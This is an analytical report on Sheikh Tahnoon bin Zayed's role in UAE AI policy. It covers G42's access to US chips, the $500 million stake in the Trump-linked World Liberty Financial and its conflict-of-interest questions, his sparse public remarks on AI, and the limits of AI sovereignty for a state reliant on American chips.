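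State-backed companies took measures to protect their workers and kept building through the war, people familiar with the project told the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah in September. TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) had reported in June that the first phase would open before the end of the year. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still gave 2026 as the expected start for the first 200 megawatts, only 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, so the May 2025 announcement is a poor guide to how much computing power G42 has today.

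### The World Liberty Financial stake

Members of the Trump and Witkoff families founded World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company, in 2024. Steve Witkoff, one of the founders, became Trump's Middle East envoy. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon signed a contract to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million. The Journal revealed the deal a year later, and a World Liberty spokesperson then confirmed it to Fortune (Weiss, 2026, *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto*).

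The price valued the whole company at about $1.02 billion ($500 million divided by 0.49). Its only product at the time was a cryptocurrency token that it sold to investors.

Of the first $250 million instalment, $187 million went to Trump family entities and at least $31 million was set to go to entities linked to the Witkoffs, according to Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026). That left at most $32 million, or 13 per cent, for the company and anyone else. World Liberty's spokesperson described the deal as "raising capital", even though most of this payment went to the founders' families.

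Trump later disclosed $263 million in income from selling World Liberty equity, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. This is more than his whole family's share of the first instalment, so the buyers had probably paid at least part of the second.

The deal also tied World Liberty to G42, where the two men who signed for Sheikh Tahnoon hold senior positions. After the investment, Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board, and another G42 executive, Fiacc Larkin, became an adviser. In August 2026, a few weeks after World Liberty won preliminary approval for a national trust bank, the Journal reported that Sheikh Tahnoon and his co-investors held 49 per cent of its bank-holding company, according to The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026).

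MGX's $2 billion investment in Binance also helped World Liberty, because MGX paid in USD1, World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. The issuer receives a dollar for each new token and holds it in reserve, typically in safe assets such as short-term government debt. It keeps the interest until a holder redeems the token. At 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year. The Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that, according to a Bloomberg estimate that the Democrats quote.

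So MGX gave World Liberty a large new source of interest income rather than $2 billion outright, and that income would last only as long as someone held the tokens. In July 2025 Binance still had more than $2 billion of USD1. Keeping the tokens was Binance's decision, and Binance had legal matters of its own with the US government. The Securities and Exchange Commission dropped a lawsuit against it in May 2025, and Trump pardoned its founder, Changpeng Zhao, that October. The choice of USD1 may also have made commercial sense for Sheikh Tahnoon, since the 49 per cent stake presumably carried a share of World Liberty's profits.

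### Did the stake buy the chips?

The Senate Banking Democrats say the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. They list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investment, including the chip decisions, a $1.4 billion arms sale and clearance for G42 to invest in the American chip company Cerebras. Their report is partisan, and they pad the list by counting G42's announcement of its own compute framework as the tenth action. They also say Sheikh Tahnoon owns MGX, but he is only known to chair it.

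The Democrats have a better argument that doesn't depend on the count. Whether or not anyone discussed chips, the president's family created a conflict of interest by secretly taking a large sum from a foreign official whose company needed a decision from the president's government.

White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that Trump's assets are in a trust managed by his children and that "there are no conflicts of interest". This is a weak answer, because Eric Trump helps run World Liberty and signed the deal, and the proceeds appeared in the president's financial disclosure. World Liberty called any link between the investment and the administration's actions on chips "100% false".

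Helberg made a stronger reply at the February hearing. He said the accusation assumes that the UAE obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, but the United States wants to export AI chips. On this account, the aim was to tie the UAE to American technology before China could, and the policy had begun under Biden. Biden's support for the Microsoft deal fits this explanation well. The November 2025 decision does too, because Humain, a Saudi state-backed company with no known part in the World Liberty deal, received permission for the same number of chips on the same day. The pace also fits, since ten months after the World Liberty contract, G42 had a licence for a third of the chips it had hoped to get in a year.

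But Biden's policy explains the direction of the July 2026 rule better than its terms. Biden's rule would have kept a cap on the UAE's purchases, while the July 2026 rule sets no limit on how many chips G42 may buy. Commerce Department staff had warned that China might obtain the technology, according to a Politico report that Warren cites. Warren also notes that the UAE belongs to none of the international export-control groups, unlike every other country in its new category. Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment this time.

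One innocent explanation for that difference is that the UAE was a close and vocal supporter of the American campaign in the war. Just Security thinks the administration probably wanted to reward that support and revive stalled investments, and adds that the Trump family's financial ties "may also have helped". A CNBC story, reposted as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), found no evidence in the rule that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it, though a published regulation is unlikely to contain such evidence.

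The UAE would probably have received many American chips without the stake, but it is much less clear that G42 would have received them on such loose terms.

The Commerce Department's internal records could help to settle this. In her letter of August 2026, Warren asks for any analysis of whether Chinese military or intelligence bodies could gain access to G42's chips, and asks whether other departments raised objections. Earlier drafts of the rule would also help. The charge would look weaker if officials had proposed the G42 and MGX provisions in writing on military or strategic grounds, and stronger if political appointees had added them late, over objections and without a recorded reason. The most direct evidence would be messages between Sheikh Tahnoon's representatives and the Trump or Witkoff families from around January 2025, especially any that mention chips. The buyers' own valuation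 of World Liberty would show whether they treated the purchase as an ordinary investment.

Democrats will be able to demand some of these records after they take control of Congress on 3 January 2027. Robert Garcia, the incoming chairman of the House Oversight Committee, sent 12 preservation notices on 18 November, according to *5 high-profile Trump allies facing scrutiny from Democrats* (Stevenson, 2026). The notices instruct recipients to keep documents on subjects including alleged conflicts of interest involving the Trump family, but don't establish misconduct. The recipients include Trump's relatives and senior officials, according to *US Democrats prepare probes into Trump family, administration* (Associated Press, 2026).

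Other Democrats have focused on the chip rule. A letter released by Rep. Kamlager-Dove's office questions whether political influence affected it. In a July Senate Banking Committee statement, Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, to testify. As the committee's senior Democrat, she is in line to become its chair. Congress could subpoena files from the Commerce Department and World Liberty, but probably could not obtain records held in Abu Dhabi.

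## What he has said about AI, sovereignty and the United States

Sheikh Tahnoon's recent public remarks on AI are mostly about money, electricity and data centres. He has given no extensive interviews, so his views reach the public through short posts on X, official accounts of meetings and announcements from the boards he chairs. In October 2026 state media reported him saying that Abu Dhabi wanted to help develop AI as well as use it. That comes close to a claim of AI sovereignty, a state's ability to run and govern AI on infrastructure, data and models it controls. Abu Dhabi is only partly sovereign by that standard, because its most advanced data centres need American chips.

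### How his views become public

In mid-2026, the Abu Dhabi Media Office's page of news about Sheikh Tahnoon had 24 headlines. Sixteen were about meetings he had chaired, and only one was for a statement by him, about ADIA's fiftieth anniversary.

Newspapers sometimes report his statements as stronger than they were. On 12 October 2026 he wrote on X, in Arabic, that he had met Dan Simkowitz, co-president of the American bank Morgan Stanley, and that they had "reviewed" the capital needed to expand AI and the technology's effects on work and the world economy (translated). Al Bayan reported this under a headline saying he had declared that AI "is reshaping the global economic and investment landscape" (also translated). He may well agree with that, as most technology investors would, but in the post he used "reshaping" to describe shifts in financial markets, in a sentence on stock market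 flotations and digital assets.

A former G42 engineer told Wired, in the profile that Wildcats and Black Sheep reposted, that Sheikh Tahnoon had ordered his staff to build him either a business with $100 million in annual revenue or a technology that would make him famous. This is a second-hand account from one unnamed person, and G42 declined to comment on specific details in the article. If it is accurate, he wanted more public credit for technology than his official statements suggest.

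### Hydra

His interest in AI goes back at least to the mid-2000s, when he paid for Hydra, a chess computer the size of a refrigerator. For a while many people thought it was the best chess player in the world. His company Royal Group developed it, using 32 processors and custom chips. Anyone could download rival chess programs and run them on an ordinary PC, but only one person at a time could use Hydra at full power.

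By the summer of 2005, Sheikh Tahnoon was using the chess computer Hydra so often that its own developers struggled to get a turn. Its chief architect, Chrilly Donninger, wrote on a chess forum that the sponsor "loves to play day and night with Hydra". Sheikh Tahnoon entered online tournaments under the username zor_champ, with the computer as his partner, and usually won. One engineer told Wired that Sheikh Tahnoon "loved the power of man plus machine". He also started a robotics company, which made a humanoid robot called REEM-C.

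Hydra shows that he was a serious user of AI long before sovereign wealth funds began investing in it. It is much weaker evidence of what he thinks about AI now, because using a computer to play chess raises few of the questions that using one to govern does. The project's end may be more instructive, because it showed that buying exceptional hardware had given him only a temporary lead. Other chess computers overtook Hydra within a few years, and the team shut it down in the late 2000s.

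### Investment and electricity

The topics in the Morgan Stanley post seem to reflect his own business interests, including MGX's fundraising, the possible OpenAI and Anthropic flotations, and his stake in World Liberty. He listed the future of work among the topics but gave no opinion on it, although it is the subject that matters most to ordinary employees, including those of the Abu Dhabi government, which plans to run fully on AI by 2027.

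He was a little more specific about energy. On 9 June 2026 he wrote about meeting KR Sridhar, head of the American fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. According to Al Bayan, they discussed the need for more varied sources of power that would be reliable and help lower costs. Sheikh Tahnoon described data centres as "strategic infrastructure for the AI economy" (translated from Arabic).

This concern is well founded. At full capacity, the planned UAE-US campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The campus is planned at five gigawatts, which implies current demand of roughly 20 gigawatts. Its first 200 megawatts would add only about 1 per cent, so any serious shortage would come later in construction. Cheap power has been one of the Gulf's main attractions for AI companies. That attraction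 would weaken if the campus drove up electricity prices for everyone else, or if developers had to price in the risk of more Iranian attacks.

### What he seems to mean by sovereignty

His fullest recent statement on AI policy comes from the AI Council's meeting on 6 October 2026. The state news agency WAM paraphrased his remarks in Arabic, and Al Bayan carried its report. In translation, the report says he affirmed that Abu Dhabi's ambition "goes beyond adopting technologies" to helping develop them and shaping the economy built on them. He gave priority to investment, research and international partnerships that would build a scientific base in the emirate, so that its people and institutions could produce knowledge, found new industries and develop a form of government based on AI.

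He described something closer to capability than to independence, and WAM's account does not use the word sovereignty. He treated foreign partners as a means of building the base at home. On this view, a country can count as a serious AI power while importing its chips, provided its own people can do valuable work with them. That is a reasonable aim for a small state, since hardly any country could make the most advanced chips by itself. It is also distinct from sovereignty in the strict sense, and easier to achieve.

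Some of his actions fit the stated priority well. The council supports open-source models, and in late 2025 the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced a scholarship in his name for undergraduates at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

But much of the money has gone abroad. In September 2024 MGX joined the asset manager BlackRock, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners in a plan to invest more than $100 billion, largely in data centres and power plants across the United States. The chip designer Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI joined later. These investments may earn good returns and help build useful relationships, but the assets are on American soil and subject to American law, so they add nothing directly to the computing power that Abu Dhabi controls. The investments might still strengthen computing at home if they help to secure chips and expertise, which is probably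 part of their purpose.

### Partnership with the United States

His travel shows his commitment to working with the United States more clearly than his statements do. In the summer of 2024 he visited Elon Musk in Texas, trained in jiujitsu with Mark Zuckerberg, and met Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. At the White House he met President Biden, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

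Tahnoon next visited the United States in March 2025. Donald Trump posted that the talks were meant to "increase our partnership for the advancing of our economic and technological futures", according to the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank. Middle East Eye, in *UAE spymaster's trip to US shows AI is in*, interpreted the visit as a sign that AI now ranked above Israel's war on Gaza among the UAE's priorities with Trump. The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced in a headline that Tahnoon had discussed "strategic partnership prospects" with the president.

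The May 2025 campus and G42's November 2025 board meeting are also indirect evidence of his position. He presumably supported both, since he leads the AI Council and chaired the board. But institutions draft the official announcements of such events, so phrases in them about trust or shared values shouldn't be quoted as his personal beliefs.

His diplomatic role may explain why he says so little. Kristian Coates Ulrichsen, a scholar of Gulf politics at Rice University, told Wired that Sheikh Tahnoon tends to be given difficult diplomatic work and has handled relations with Iran, Qatar and Israel. Someone who negotiates with rival governments has little to gain from publishing detailed opinions. Saying little also helps him as a businessman, because critics and shareholders have few promises to hold him to.

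### Risk, safety and human control

Sheikh Tahnoon's two posts and WAM's paraphrase of him do not mention AI safety, misuse or human control. These are brief accounts of meetings about finance, energy and economic strategy, so they are poor evidence that he is unconcerned. But the council meeting would have been a natural occasion to address human control, because a government that runs fully on AI has to settle which decisions officials will still make and how residents can challenge those made by AI.

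Other Emiratis have discussed the dangers. The UAE's cybersecurity chief, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, warned that terrorist groups were using new technologies to incite violence and avoid detection, and argued that "technology alone is not enough", as Aletihad (2026) reported. Sheikh Tahnoon may share this view, given his security post, but it would be wrong to quote it as his. It would also be wrong to attribute to him G42's statement to Wired that it was committed to "responsible innovation".

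His critics worry more that AI will give the Emirati state too much control than that humans will lose control of AI. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told Wired that the UAE would want AI to develop in ways that suit police states. An engineer who worked at G42 when ToTok launched told the magazine that AI analysed all of the chat app's calls and messages for activity the government considered suspicious. ToTok's representatives denied that the app was spyware. The engineer is unnamed, like the American officials, but adds to their account by speaking from inside the company. If the engineer's claim is true, better safeguards against AI errors would not have met the critics' objection, because the system was doing what its operators wanted.

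The headline of Middle East Monitor's *UAE spymaster who wants to ‘eliminate all threats’ seeks an iron grip* (2026) attributes the quoted wish to him but doesn't identify the original speaker or occasion. The article appeared on 2 October, a day after Arabi21, an Arabic news site, summarised the Guardian's investigation of him. The phrase may come from that investigation, but this is only a guess based on the dates. It could be his own remark about national security, someone else's description of him or a loose translation. Without the original context, it is not evidence of his views on AI.

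### Can a state that relies on American chips be sovereign in AI?

It can be in some respects, because the UAE controls the land, the electricity supply and physical access to the buildings. Wired reported in January 2025 that most of G42's technology and data centres were in Zayed Military City, a restricted area, and that all its staff needed security clearance. Open-source models also help, because once a developer has released the weights, Abu Dhabi can run and adapt the model without asking permission each time.

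Chips are the weak point because every model needs them. A change in US export rules could stop G42 from expanding or replacing old hardware, though it would not by itself shut down the chips already installed. American leverage is therefore strongest over future growth, which most of Abu Dhabi's plans depend on.

G42's break with Huawei is the best evidence that partnership with the United States narrows the UAE's choices. In August 2023 the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's AI chips to the Middle East, and companies using Huawei equipment could not expect to get any. G42 chose to drop Huawei, which probably made commercial sense, but it did so under conditions set by a foreign government.

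Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes Trump's approach to the region as aimed partly at "consolidating the dominance of American firms". G42's chip permission expires in April 2027, which supports that reading. If G42 became an American company to keep its access to chips, Abu Dhabi would secure its supply by giving up control of its leading AI company, which would be at odds with a policy of AI sovereignty.

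The ties now extend to defence. The two countries are setting up Task Force Talon Synapse, a joint military AI unit in Abu Dhabi with about 20 specialists, according to *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit* (Ata, 2026). The unit is too small to make the Emirati armed forces dependent on Washington, but changing technology partners becomes harder when intelligence and security work also relies on them.

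The opposite argument is that the UAE could do much less alone. With American chips it can attract engineers, train its own models and sell computing power abroad. It also has some bargaining power, because American AI developers want Gulf capital and electricity. Al Shamsi and Al Hammadi (2026), in *The UAE-US partnership and the rise of ‘algo-diplomacy’*, present the growing ties between Abu Dhabi and Silicon Valley as a new form of cooperation. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* points out that Washington dealt with its worries about G42 through monitoring, diplomacy and commercial incentives rather than exclusion. That omits the 2023 restrictions but fairly describes what followed.

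Wired suggested that American leverage could also decline as rival chips improve, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told the magazine that AI is harder to restrict than nuclear material. MGX had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI's Sam Altman about a venture to make an alternative to Nvidia's chips. But another supplier only helps if Abu Dhabi can use it without losing Nvidia, and G42's experience with Huawei suggests that this would not be possible with a Chinese supplier. A former senior US security official called the Emiratis "consummate hedgers", though they have much less room to hedge in advanced chips than they had in 2022.

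Partnership seems to have increased what Abu Dhabi can build while reducing its freedom to choose suppliers. The April 2027 deadline will be a good test of how far that dependence goes. If G42 can keep buying chips while under Emirati control, Sheikh Tahnoon could fairly argue that cooperation strengthened the country's position. Having to sell a majority stake to keep that access would make it much easier to argue that partnership narrowed Abu Dhabi's choices.
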